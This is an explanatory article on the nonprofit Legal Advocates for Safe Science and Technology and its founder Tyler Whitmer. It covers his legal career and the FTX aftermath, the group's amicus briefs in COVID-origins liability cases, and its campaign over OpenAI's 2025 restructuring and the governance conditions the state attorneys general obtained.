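# Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST): founding, mission and Tyler Whitmer's leadership

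## Tyler Whitmer's legal career and the founding of LASST in 2024

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is a small American nonprofit that uses court filings, public advocacy and public records requests to reduce the risk of catastrophes from artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial trial lawyer, founded it in 2024 and runs it as president and chief executive. LASST says on its fundraising profile that it uses legal advocacy to make scientific and technological advances safer "for people and the planet."

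Most AI safety organizations do technical research or policy analysis, and few go to court. When Whitmer spoke at Harvard in March 2026, the Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026) described LASST as the first impact-litigation nonprofit dedicated to the safe development of AI. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so "first" is probably LASST's own claim, but it is plausible. The Legal Priorities Project had earlier had a similar idea for biosecurity. In *Interview subjects for impact litigation project*, its staff wrote that they were building a team to use lawsuits against existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The group later narrowed its focus to AI and became LawAI, which describes its work in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* as legal research and the training of legal experts.

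Impact litigation means bringing or supporting lawsuits chosen to change the law or an industry's conduct, beyond the result for one client. The standard example is climate litigation. The Legal Priorities Project cited research showing that climate cases worldwide had doubled in six years, and that 58% of those outside the United States had ended in favor of climate goals. A cheaper way to influence a court is to file an amicus brief, a "friend of the court" filing by someone who is not a party to the case. LASST filed its first in a New York appeal over the origins of COVID-19.

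LASST is also a 501(c)(3), the US tax status of a charity. Donors can generally deduct their gifts from taxable income, and the law restricts LASST's political activity and bars it from campaigning for candidates.

### Quinn Emanuel

Whitmer spent more than 15 years as an associate and then a partner at Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan, a firm that handles only litigation. Legal 500's *Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan, LLP* credits the firm with a successful record in "bet-the-company" disputes, which a client may not survive losing. Chambers, another legal directory, cites its experience in bringing high-value claims against financial institutions.

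Whitmer spent much of his time there suing banks. By his own account, his early work included litigation about deceptive lending practices at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He then spent most of a decade on Lehman Brothers creditors' claims against the big banks. He also worked on suits against banks brought by the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the regulator that took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

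Court listings confirm Whitmer's firm and identify some of his cases. *Tyler Whitmer (New York, NY)*, a page on the legal news site Law360, lists three: a 2003 suit by a Vanguard fund against Citibank, litigation from 2013 over the bankrupt mortgage lender Residential Capital, and a 2020 contract dispute in Illinois, *Zhu Zhai Holdings v. Ivankovich*. The years are those of the cases, and Whitmer must have joined the Vanguard suit well after it began. A second Law360 page, *Tyler G. Whitmer (Los Angeles, CA)*, almost certainly concerns the same lawyer, since the firm is the same. It counts 11 cases, including an antitrust suit against BASF Metals and two securities suits from 2020 against cryptocurrency companies. Neither page shows which side he represented, so they can't confirm his statement that he mostly represented plaintiffs.

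Whitmer wrote in a forum comment that junior lawyers at large firms, and often junior partners, have little say over their cases, so choosing to work at such a firm is often "itself the decision to represent morally compromised clients."

Whitmer resigned his partnership after what he calls a hard look at his working life during the pandemic lockdown. He writes on his profile at Manifund, a charitable funding site, that he wanted more meaningful work. By the autumn of 2022 he had left and was spending his time off meeting lawyers and other mid-career people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

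### The argument for silence

On November 2, 2022, Whitmer learned that the FTX Future Fund would pay for a project of his own. Nine days later FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy, and Whitmer wrote off the grant. Levine (2026) recalls in *FTX Does Some Effective Altruism* that the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, wanted to earn a great deal of money for effective charities. The venture ended in fraud charges. Whitmer did not describe his project publicly at the time, so it is unclear whether LASST grew out of it.

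Within weeks he published his first substantial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Many readers were frustrated that prominent figures had gone quiet about FTX. In *The relative silence on FTX/SBF is likely the result of sound legal advice* (2022), Whitmer told them to expect the quiet to last and to infer from it only that people were getting and following good legal advice.

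He then defended the advice, largely on the basis of discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit use a court's power to obtain documents and testimony. Even a blameless witness has to pay a lawyer hundreds of dollars an hour, hand over messages and prepare for hours of questioning by someone who may be hostile. A public statement gives opposing lawyers something to compare with everything else the person has written, and an innocent mistake can look sinister. Whitmer wrote that even his smartest clients had trouble separating what they knew before a dispute from what they read in the press afterward. A truthful statement about what someone knows now can therefore make it look as if they knew it years ago.

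Whitmer cared more about the part of the argument that concerned other people. A useful public account has to mention colleagues, or describe events closely enough for a sharp reader to identify them, which draws the lawyers' attention to them. Confused public statements also lead investigators to spend time on false leads. The bankruptcy estate pays for that time, which leaves less for creditors who have already lost money. Whitmer expected the facts to come out slowly through the courts anyway. In a later comment he gave a stricter rule, that the way to avoid legal risk is to stay silent after the fact and say only what is absolutely necessary through the formal process.

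Oliver Habryka, a commenter, objected that Whitmer had listed the costs of speaking publicly about FTX without estimating them. Habryka guessed that a leader who wrote publicly about FTX had less than a 10% chance of being substantially involved in legal proceedings, which would require about $10,000 in fees and 25 hours. At 10%, the expected loss is $1,000 and 2.5 hours, which he thought most leaders would happily accept. He also argued that lawyers are too cautious because clients blame them for risks they missed and almost never for good ideas they talked someone out of.

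Whitmer accepted the sum as a minimum. He thought the inputs were low, though not by a factor of ten, and said they fit only a witness with no potential liability. An organization might have orders of magnitude more documents to search. The calculation also left out the emotional strain and every effect on third parties. He agreed that lawyers tend to be overcautious but thought this tendency was a poor guide to any particular piece of advice.

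Habryka doubted that the effects on third parties were bad. He argued that more accurate information should help a court, and offered to bet that FTX's creditors would prefer people to talk. Whitmer replied that this assumed the information would be accurate. In his experience, people who speak outside the legal process after a dispute has begun mostly add confusion, whereas testimony is at least structured and under oath. He would have bet against Habryka but saw no way to settle the bet.

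Another commenter, Peter Hartree, asked whether more than 90% of the legal risk predated the collapse. Whitmer answered that this was probably true of liability, leaving aside things like perjury and witness tampering, but strongly disagreed that it was true of the burden of being a witness. He said careless talk can turn someone's near-zero chance of involvement into a near certainty, even if the speaker named that person by mistake.

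A researcher whom Habryka was paying then looked for precedents. In the main Enron trial, the prosecution witnesses profiled by the *Wall Street Journal* were 20 Enron employees and contractors, two people from its auditor, one criminal investigator and two outsiders. None closely resembled the head of a charity that had taken a fraudster's money. A lawyer commenting as Jason thought a criminal trial was the wrong place to look, since prosecutors need to prove only the elements of the crime. He thought the heavier burden falls in civil discovery, long before any trial. The trustee recovering money for victims of Bernard Madoff's fraud had filed about 1,000 civil suits, and Jason guessed that these had led to significant discovery demands on between 1,000 and 10,000 people and organizations. He put the cost of discovery for a newly targeted third party at $10,000 to $100,000, with low confidence.

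Jason's figures were the best quantitative support for Whitmer's position. Whitmer offered none of his own, saying that producing them would take a huge amount of work and was very unlikely to change the discussion. Habryka replied that anyone who calls the silence sound is claiming that it does more good than harm, and should be able to give at least a rough estimate. That argument is hard to rebut. Whitmer proposed a phone call. His narrower claim holds up better. If lawyers give the same advice to the innocent and the guilty, silence is weak evidence of guilt, however much it harms everyone else.

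Jason, who agreed with much of the post, pointed out that this advice could leave leaders under vague suspicion for five to seven years, unable even to disclose their conflicts of interest. Whitmer called this a very serious problem. He tentatively suggested basing reforms on the facts that courts and journalists would establish, without asking anyone involved to say more. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, later described living under this kind of advice in *Personal reflections on FTX*. His advisers kept pushing back the date when they thought he could speak, though he had come to see "a lot of merit" in their caution.

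### General counsel at Effective Ventures

Whitmer soon became general counsel, the senior in-house lawyer, of Effective Ventures Foundation USA. It was one of two linked charities that served as the legal home for about a dozen effective altruism projects, including the career-advice group 80,000 Hours. The charity had received millions of dollars from FTX, and FTX's bankruptcy estate wanted the money back. The engagement was supposed to be short and part-time, but it became a full-time job for a year.

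Zach Robinson, who became the charity's chief executive in January 2023, recalls in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that in mid-2022 the two charities had a single in-house lawyer, who covered the projects operating in Britain. The American side had no full-time equivalent. After the collapse they hired a full-time legal team. They also restricted what staff and board members could say externally, on what Robinson calls strong internal and external legal advice, and loosened the policy over time. Whitmer had recommended something very similar on the forum, but the policy dates from the immediate aftermath of the crash, possibly before he arrived, so the similarity doesn't show that he devised it.

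The dispute ended in a settlement. Cameron reported in November 2023 that FTX had asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a deal requiring the American charity to pay more than $22.5 million (*FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*, 2023). On December 13, Robinson announced in *EV updates* (2023) that the two charities had together paid $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX in 2022. An outside law firm had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Robinson also announced that the charities would turn their projects into independent organizations over the next year or two. Whitmer left that month. By then, the emergency that had brought him in was largely over.

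### Founding and first-year finances

Whitmer started work on LASST after leaving Effective Ventures, intending to apply his litigation experience to global catastrophic risks. There is little public information about the founding. LASST's *Lawyer* (2026), a job advertisement, lists 2024 as the starting year, as does AIWI's *LASST*, a page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, whose staff probably got the year from LASST. Neither includes a date or state of incorporation. The full legal name, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Inc., comes from Whitmer's forum profile. His reasons for leaving Quinn Emanuel, the terms of his job at Effective Ventures and the month he left it also come from his own account.

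There is stronger evidence that LASST is based in New York. Its fundraising profile and a third-party summary of its tax filing both list New York, under the same taxpayer number, 99-1345705. The office is nominal, since LASST describes its team as fully remote, with employees and contractors in several states.

Lucido's *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and* (the site cuts the name short) summarizes LASST's first-year finances. For the 2024 filing year, it lists total revenue of about $756,000, total assets of about $668,000 and three officers, one paid about $30,000 and two unpaid. It also lists total expenses of $0, which cannot be right if LASST paid an officer.

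The summary can be checked against LASST's Form 990, the information return that most tax-exempt organizations must file with the Internal Revenue Service every year, according to ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer*. Until someone corrects the summary against the return, its other figures also warrant some caution, but they allow a rough estimate of spending. If LASST began the year with nothing, took in $756,000 and had $668,000 left at the end, it spent about $88,000, or more if it had debts outstanding at year's end.

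## The original mission and the first project: pathogen research in the courts

LASST's founding mission covers science and technology in general, though LASST names AI and biotechnology as its main concerns. The Berkman Klein Center's 2026 description of LASST mentions only AI, but the group's first project was about biology. LASST tried to persuade New York's courts not to rule out lawsuits over reckless research on dangerous viruses.

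### Why LASST turned to liability law

In the United States, judges make much of tort law, which determines who pays when someone gets hurt. Later judges look to earlier rulings, so the first few decisions about a new kind of danger can matter far more than the money at stake in them. A laboratory that expects to pay for the harm it causes also has a reason to avoid causing it, even where no regulator is watching. LASST planned to find areas with little regulation and present its arguments to judges early.

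LASST thought pathogen research was one of those areas. It worried about work on any pathogen that could start a pandemic, and especially about experiments that make one spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade existing immunity. These experiments are the most controversial kind of gain-of-function research.

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy on these experiments, but it applied only to research that federal agencies fund or sponsor. The main federal rules covering privately funded laboratories were those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold, use and transfer certain germs and toxins. The program uses a fixed list that the government updates every two years, so a newly made virus may not be on it. The 2024 policy did not provide for outside inspections, even of federally funded work. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist who signed LASST's brief,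 called the policy an honor system. It relied on researchers to foresee that an experiment might create a dangerous pathogen, and then to volunteer for months of review.

LASST concluded that tort law supplied "the only legal counterweights" to private laboratories willing to take such risks. That slightly overstates a real gap in the law, since the select agent rules also restrict private laboratories.

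Most accident claims are for negligence. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Under strict liability, which courts reserve for a few abnormally dangerous activities, the defendant is liable even if they were careful. The textbook example is blasting with dynamite. If a demolition crew takes every reasonable precaution and a rock still goes through a neighbor's roof, the neighbor would lose a negligence claim because nobody was careless, but the crew would have to pay under strict liability.

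Strict liability can affect how the crew does the job as well as who pays for the roof. Under negligence law, a careful crew pays nothing for accidents that care can't prevent, so it has no financial reason to consider whether to blast at all. Under strict liability, it has to pay for those accidents and might decide to take the building down some other way. LASST wanted laboratories to face the same choice about their most dangerous experiments. But the deterrent is limited because no laboratory could pay for a pandemic. One that would go bankrupt after the first thousand claims has no further financial reason to worry about the next million.

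### McKinniss v. EcoHealth Alliance

The case LASST chose began in October 2022 in Rockland County, north of New York City. Seven of the eight named plaintiffs sued on behalf of people who had died, and the eighth sued on her own behalf. They blamed COVID-19 on EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studies diseases passing between animals and people. They also sued its president, Peter Daszak, and three other named people, including the virologist Ralph Baric. Their complaint alleged that Baric and Daszak had "souped-up" a bat virus at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China and negligently released it.

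EcoHealth's documented connection to Wuhan was a five-year grant for work on bat coronaviruses, which it received in 2014 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. NIH also approved a subcontract with the Wuhan institute. LASST's argument about private funding therefore didn't apply to this research, which was publicly funded. LASST cared about the case because a rule made in it would also apply to private laboratories.

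Judge Sherri Eisenpress dismissed all thirteen claims in September 2023. She refused to reconsider in the New York Supreme Court's *Matter of McKinniss v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024). (In New York the Supreme Court is a trial court.)

New York judges decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing how likely it is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be and whether reasonable care could remove the risk. They also consider how common the activity is, whether it suits its location and its value to the community. In the passage that LASST reproduced, Eisenpress found that laboratory accidents are rare, that safety protocols, including federal ones, regularly reduce the risk, and that a laboratory is an appropriate place for research. She considered research into the next animal-borne disease extremely valuable. She also noted that the plaintiffs themselves repeatedly said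 reasonable care would have prevented the release.

That last point is her best one. Strict liability exists for dangers that remain after everyone has been careful. If care would have prevented the harm, victims can already sue for negligence, and there is little reason to impose extra costs on careful laboratories doing useful work. Those costs could be considerable, because a laboratory can't easily predict which of its experiments a jury might call abnormally dangerous.

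But Eisenpress's conclusions depend on her treating "scientific research" as a whole. Most research can't hurt many people, but an experiment that makes a pandemic virus more contagious could kill millions, so it may be very dangerous even if an accident is unlikely. Her point about federal safety protocols is also weaker for a private laboratory that doesn't have to follow them. LASST feared that later judges would read the opinion as ruling out strict liability for any research, "no matter how dangerous." Other judges were free to disagree with a trial court's opinion, but trial judges would have to take it much more seriously if an appeals court endorsed it.

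### The brief

LASST asked the appeals court for an opinion that would let future courts decide about strict liability case by case, based on the facts of each research project. It did not ask the court to side with the plaintiffs. LASST gave three reasons for its request: research on potential pandemic pathogens carries real dangers, including a catastrophic pandemic; laboratory accidents are more common than people assume, and advancing technology is making them more likely; and the dangers of some of this research almost certainly outweigh the benefits.

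Three experts signed the brief: Chan, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos. Quinn Emanuel, Whitmer's former firm, represented them and LASST for free. The brief drew heavily on the final report of the Pathogens Project, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had organized. LASST called that report the closest thing to a consensus in this disputed field. But all three signers had served on the task force that wrote it, so their signatures add little independent support.

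In its public explanation of the project, LASST also cited an analysis by Geetha Jeyapragasan at MIT. Counting both accidents and deliberate misuse, she estimated that identifying a single new pandemic-capable virus does far more expected harm than good. Her estimate concerns the search for dangerous viruses in nature, so it provides little direct evidence about experiments that enhance them.

LASST's position on the law went further than its request to the court. It holds that research on potential pandemic pathogens should carry strict liability when a laboratory does it at an inappropriate biosafety level, meaning with weaker containment than the work requires. This position is moderate, but it fits poorly with the theory of strict liability. Using the wrong level of containment is already a failure of care, so a court could answer, much as Eisenpress did, that negligence law is enough.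 The case for strict liability is stronger for accidents that would still happen at a laboratory with the right containment.

LASST acknowledged that politics or anti-vaccine sentiment seemed to be driving some of the COVID-19 origins suits, but said that it was itself pro-vaccine and politically independent. It takes no formal position on how the pandemic began, though it considers a leak from the Wuhan institute a credible theory. It also said it was not trying to change the outcome of any origins case.

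### What the courts did

On March 12, 2025, four judges of the New York Appellate Division denied LASST and the three experts permission to file the brief. The order, *McKinniss v Ecohealth Alliance, Inc* (2025), gives no reasons, though it notes that someone had filed papers opposing the request. LASST's fundraising profile mentions "amicus briefs in COVID-origins litigation" but not the refusal. It is unclear whether the court has since decided the appeal.

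LASST got further in federal court. Susan Heath, whose husband died of COVID-19 in 2021, had sued EcoHealth for negligence and strict liability under New York law. A trial judge dismissed her claims in December 2024. Alexander (2025), writing on a blog about drug and medical device litigation, called the claims contrived and noted that the alleged link to Wuhan was $76,000 of grant money. On appeal, LASST appeared as a friend of the court with Lipsitch and Lentzos, but without Chan. Quinn Emanuel again served as counsel.

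The Second Circuit ruled against Heath in *Heath v. EcoHealth Alliance* (2025). Her negligence claim failed because she had said in her own complaint that EcoHealth had no supervision or control over the Wuhan institute. On strict liability, the judges found that she had plausibly alleged only that EcoHealth funded coronavirus research in general. That was enough to reject the claim, but they added that biomedical research is common and valuable, and that reasonable care can eliminate its risk. This is close to the reasoning LASST had objected to in McKinniss, and the judges did not discuss LASST's brief. The damage to LASST's position is limited because the judges issued the decision as a summary order, which later courts don't have to follow.

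Thirteen days later a different New York appeals court took a narrower approach. According to FindLaw's *Golden v. EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*, the judges assumed that the complaint's allegations were true and asked what each defendant had done, not "whether the virus itself is dangerous." EcoHealth and Daszak had funded the Wuhan research, but the plaintiffs did not claim that they controlled the laboratory or its methods, and the judges concluded that funding alone was not abnormally dangerous. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal in *Jenny Golden, etc. v EcoHealth Alliance Inc* (2026).

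Golden comes close to what LASST wanted. It leaves open whether a laboratory that runs a reckless experiment could be strictly liable. It should also count for more in New York than the federal order in Heath, because it is a state appellate ruling on state law. There is no sign that LASST influenced it. The ruling also limits LASST's theory, since an organization that pays for dangerous work and leaves the experiments to someone else will be hard to sue.

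The ruling does support LASST's belief that early decisions influence later ones. The Golden judges cited the trial ruling in Heath and two New York trial court decisions from 2023, one of them from Rockland County. They also declined to assume that experts disagree about the origin of the pandemic, because the subject required expert guidance that nobody had provided. Judges may therefore want the kind of scientific help LASST offers, although the pandemic's origin is the one question on which LASST takes no position.

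Heath later asked the US Supreme Court to take her case. America's Frontline Doctors, which had campaigned against COVID-19 vaccine mandates, filed a brief supporting her in January 2026, according to its *Certificate of Service* (2026). LASST had said it might file more briefs depending on how other origins cases turned out, but its McKinniss and Heath briefs are the only two in these court records.

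### Federal policy since 2024

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The replacement came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is much stricter about public money. It bans federal funding for experiments that could have serious consequences for society and that produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. Researchers still judge their own proposals first, as they did under the system Chan criticized. But a new independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers deny doing such work, and violators can lose federal life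 sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

The policy changes less for privately funded research. Universities and other institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must now report dangerous gain-of-function work even when it is not federally funded. The policy strongly encourages but does not require companies that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight, and refusing may hurt their chances of federal funding later. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require new legislation, and a government working group is to explore privately funded work.

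Other recent federal rules have the same limit. A draft biosafety policy from NIH (2026) would cover many more kinds of hazardous research than the current guidelines, but still only at institutions that NIH supports. New rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA also apply only to federally funded science, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, which argues that Congress should extend them to everyone else.

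Scientists disagree about whether the new funding ban will help. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues for investing in safer facilities and training rather than prohibiting work that could help detect and treat disease. Lipsitch has long wanted tighter rules, but in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report, he warns that these could be either too lax or too strict in practice.

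## OpenAI's restructuring and xAI's corporate records, 2024 to 2025

While courts were rejecting its arguments about pathogens, LASST was also asking two state attorneys general to enforce an existing duty against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In the pathogen cases, it had asked judges to leave room for a new kind of liability.

### How a charity controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, worried that Google would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders did not want a company that answers to shareholders to control something so powerful. OpenAI's legal purpose was therefore "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity," and building AGI was only one way to do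 that.

Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million, but by 2019 it expected to need billions. It set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, with safeguards that Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition including LASST, later listed in an open letter. The nonprofit owned the entity that managed the subsidiary, so its board could directly stop the release of a dangerous model, for example. The mission came before profit. OpenAI also capped investors' returns. Under a cap of 100 times the investment, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. AGI would belong to the nonprofit, and Microsoft, a key investor, would have no rights to it. In its charter, OpenAI had also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

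State attorneys general could enforce much of this because charity law relies on them for oversight. Shareholders can sue a company's directors for neglecting them, but a charity has no shareholders, and the people it is supposed to benefit usually can't sue on its behalf. OpenAI answered to two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it was incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it held its charitable assets. Because the nonprofit ran the business, their authority over the nonprofit extended to the business.

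In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended this arrangement. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic is also a PBC, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). OpenAI's PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and pay for charitable work in areas like health care, education and science.

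In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers later defended the need for a new structure. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because OpenAI could not offer them ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made their funding conditional on a change in structure. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI without it.

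This is a serious argument, since a nonprofit that controls a failing company has little influence over AGI. But OpenAI was not obviously short of money. It had raised more than $46 billion since the previous October, according to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's AI newsletter. Investors did care about the structure, since they could reportedly ask for most of that money back if the restructuring missed its deadlines. That still doesn't explain why the nonprofit had to give up control, because OpenAI could have simplified its shares and removed the profit caps while leaving the nonprofit in charge.

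### The April and May letters

LASST first helped Encode, an AI policy group, with an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission. LASST and Encode then helped form Not For Private Gain, which took its case directly to the attorneys general.

The coalition sent its first letter on April 17, 2025, and published it six days later. According to Obsolete, its three main authors were Whitmer; Sunny Gandhi, Encode's political director; and Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. The Obsolete journalist disclosed past work for Hedley's former employer and a position at one of Encode's funders. More than 30 people signed the letter, including nine former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

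A separate group of California nonprofits had concentrated on whether OpenAI's charity would get a fair price for what it was giving up. Not For Private Gain argued that no price could be fair, because the nonprofit's purpose was to make sure AGI went well and no amount of money would let it buy back the influence it already had over a leading AI company. It compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. It asked the attorneys general to investigate, stop the restructuring and make sure the nonprofit's board had the staff, information and independence to stand up to management.

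An OpenAI spokesperson said that the nonprofit would grow stronger as the business grew (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The spokesperson compared the planned public benefit corporation to Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work," and to Musk's company xAI. The coalition replied that none of the former employees who had signed the letter worked at Anthropic.

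On May 5 OpenAI changed course and said that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC. Fortune (2025) noted that former employees and other charities had petitioned both attorneys general to block the earlier plan. Whitmer disagreed with the many people who took the announcement as a victory. A week later he and his coauthors, now including Vivian Dong of LASST, sent the attorneys general a second letter. Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that "control" of a PBC could mean very little.

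The argument began with directors' duties. OpenAI's existing operating agreement put the mission first. PBC directors, by default, have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, even if the nonprofit picked them. If the nonprofit fired them for releasing an unsafe model, their replacements would have the same divided duty. In 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, Whitmer explained that the nonprofit currently had "its hand on the lever" but under the new plan would only decide whose hand was on it.

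The attorneys general would lose influence over the business for the same reason. They could still police the nonprofit, but that would not let them direct the business if the nonprofit no longer could. Shareholders would be responsible for enforcing the PBC's mission, and most of them would prefer higher profits. Whitmer knew of no reported case in which a shareholder had successfully sued to enforce a PBC's mission, although Delaware had passed its PBC law more than a decade earlier. Even a successful suit might come years after a dangerous model had been released.

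The weakest part of this argument is the coalition's suggestion that directors might feel legally bound to choose profit over the mission. Whitmer himself pointed out that Delaware courts give boards a lot of deference, which should also protect directors who give up some profit for safety. The bigger problem is that nobody outside the company could force unwilling directors to make that choice. The lack of past cases supports that worry, though it doesn't prove that a strong case would fail.

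The coalition asked that the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its public founding document, put the mission above all other interests. It also asked that either the nonprofit or an independent body have enough power to enforce that duty.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, after agreeing to 20 conditions in return for a promise from the attorneys general not to object. They had no formal power to approve the deal in advance, according to Whitmer, but they could have sued to undo it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the earlier structure and the December plan. Its main findings are these:

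| | Earlier structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Direct management | Votes as a minority shareholder | Veto on safety and security; appoints directors and can fire them |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |
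| AGI reserved for the nonprofit | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing and assist | Yes | No by default | Yes, but not in the certificate of incorporation |

The most important condition is that on safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit exercises its veto through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Whitmer thought it was at least arguable that the SSC could decide for itself what counts as a safety issue, which would make it very powerful.

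But the SSC had only four members, all part-time volunteers, and three of them also sat on the PBC's board. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only nonprofit director who did not sit on both boards. The settlement therefore relies on the same people to decide one way as directors of a charity and possibly the opposite way as directors of a company. The attorneys general required the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who was not on the PBC's board. Whitmer would have preferred the two boards to share only about two members.

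Shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but it would be hard for them to use this power against the nonprofit. If the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares have to support it. Shareholders also can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

Senior PBC executives must be available to meet with the offices of the attorneys general every quarter, and a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The PBC must report publicly on its mission every year, whereas Delaware normally requires only a report to shareholders every other year. The attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks the terms.

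Whitmer thought the new certificate also made shareholder suits more promising, since a judge would no longer have to weigh safety against profit. But only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a private PBC can bring such a suit. At the valuation implied by the nonprofit's stake, 2% of OpenAI is worth about $10 billion. If OpenAI went public, $2 million of shares would be enough.

It is harder to say whether the nonprofit got a good price. Its 26% stake is much larger than the one in the December plan, but it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps, which could have been worth far more if OpenAI built AGI. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to an undisclosed number of additional shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worried that the warrant would give the nonprofit a reason to favor speed over caution, including when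 the SSC decides whether to release a model.

The clearest loss was that the new terms let both Microsoft and the PBC commercialize AGI. Microsoft can do so independently, and it keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032. The coalition called the change "a poignant loss" because OpenAI was founded to keep AGI away from profit-driven owners.

### Whitmer's verdict

A week later, in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Whitmer judged the settlement against three baselines. (80,000 Hours was a project of Effective Ventures when he was general counsel there, and the interviewer largely agreed with him.) He had no doubt it was better than the December plan. He thought one could reasonably argue that it improved on how OpenAI had really been operating before that plan, but he found it harder to call it a great deal. Compared with what OpenAI was supposed to be when it began in 2015,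 he called it "just a bad deal," though he allowed that the original vision may have been naive.

He also said OpenAI might have made an extreme opening offer in December so that its critics would later celebrate a compromise, though he didn't claim to know this. That possibility is a good reason not to give the first comparison too much weight.

The comparison with OpenAI's recent past is the hardest. The nonprofit formally lost a great deal of power, but a listener argued that its control had been a fiction for years, and there is some evidence for this. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power and fired Altman as chief executive, but almost all of OpenAI's employees backed him and he soon got his job back. A narrower power that attorneys general are watching may be more useful than a broad one the board can't use.

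The same episode is also a reason to doubt the SSC. Blocking a major release could cost OpenAI billions of dollars, and SSC members would face pressure from employees, management and Microsoft. Whitmer said that leaving the job to four volunteers would be "a big failure mode." He wanted the SSC to have its own full-time staff, and the nonprofit to have a chief executive independent of the company. As of that interview, he knew of no announced plans for staff to support the SSC.

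### Did the campaign matter?

Whitmer said the outside pressure felt like it had a big impact, but that its true effect may be unknowable. His coalition had tried to save the attorneys general work by explaining how ordinary corporate governance questions would look if AGI transformed the world. He also thought public support had given the attorneys general more confidence against a rich opponent.

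He mentioned, as a small sign of influence, that one of the official agreements used the word "primacy" for the mission's status. The coalition had used the word often, and he said it was not a standard term. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had used the word first. The coalition's May letter quotes a 2023 version of OpenAI's website that promised the "primacy of the mission above all."

The terms of the settlement are better evidence. In May, Whitmer said that the PBC's certificate should put the mission ahead of the balancing of interests, at least in critical situations such as those involving the safety of a new model. OpenAI's lawyers were still describing a PBC whose directors would balance all three interests listed in Delaware law. By October, the certificate contained a rule much like the one Whitmer had suggested. The nonprofit's power to fire directors, which the coalition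 had also requested, is weaker evidence because OpenAI's lawyers had already promised it in a letter dated May 15, the day the coalition published its own letter.

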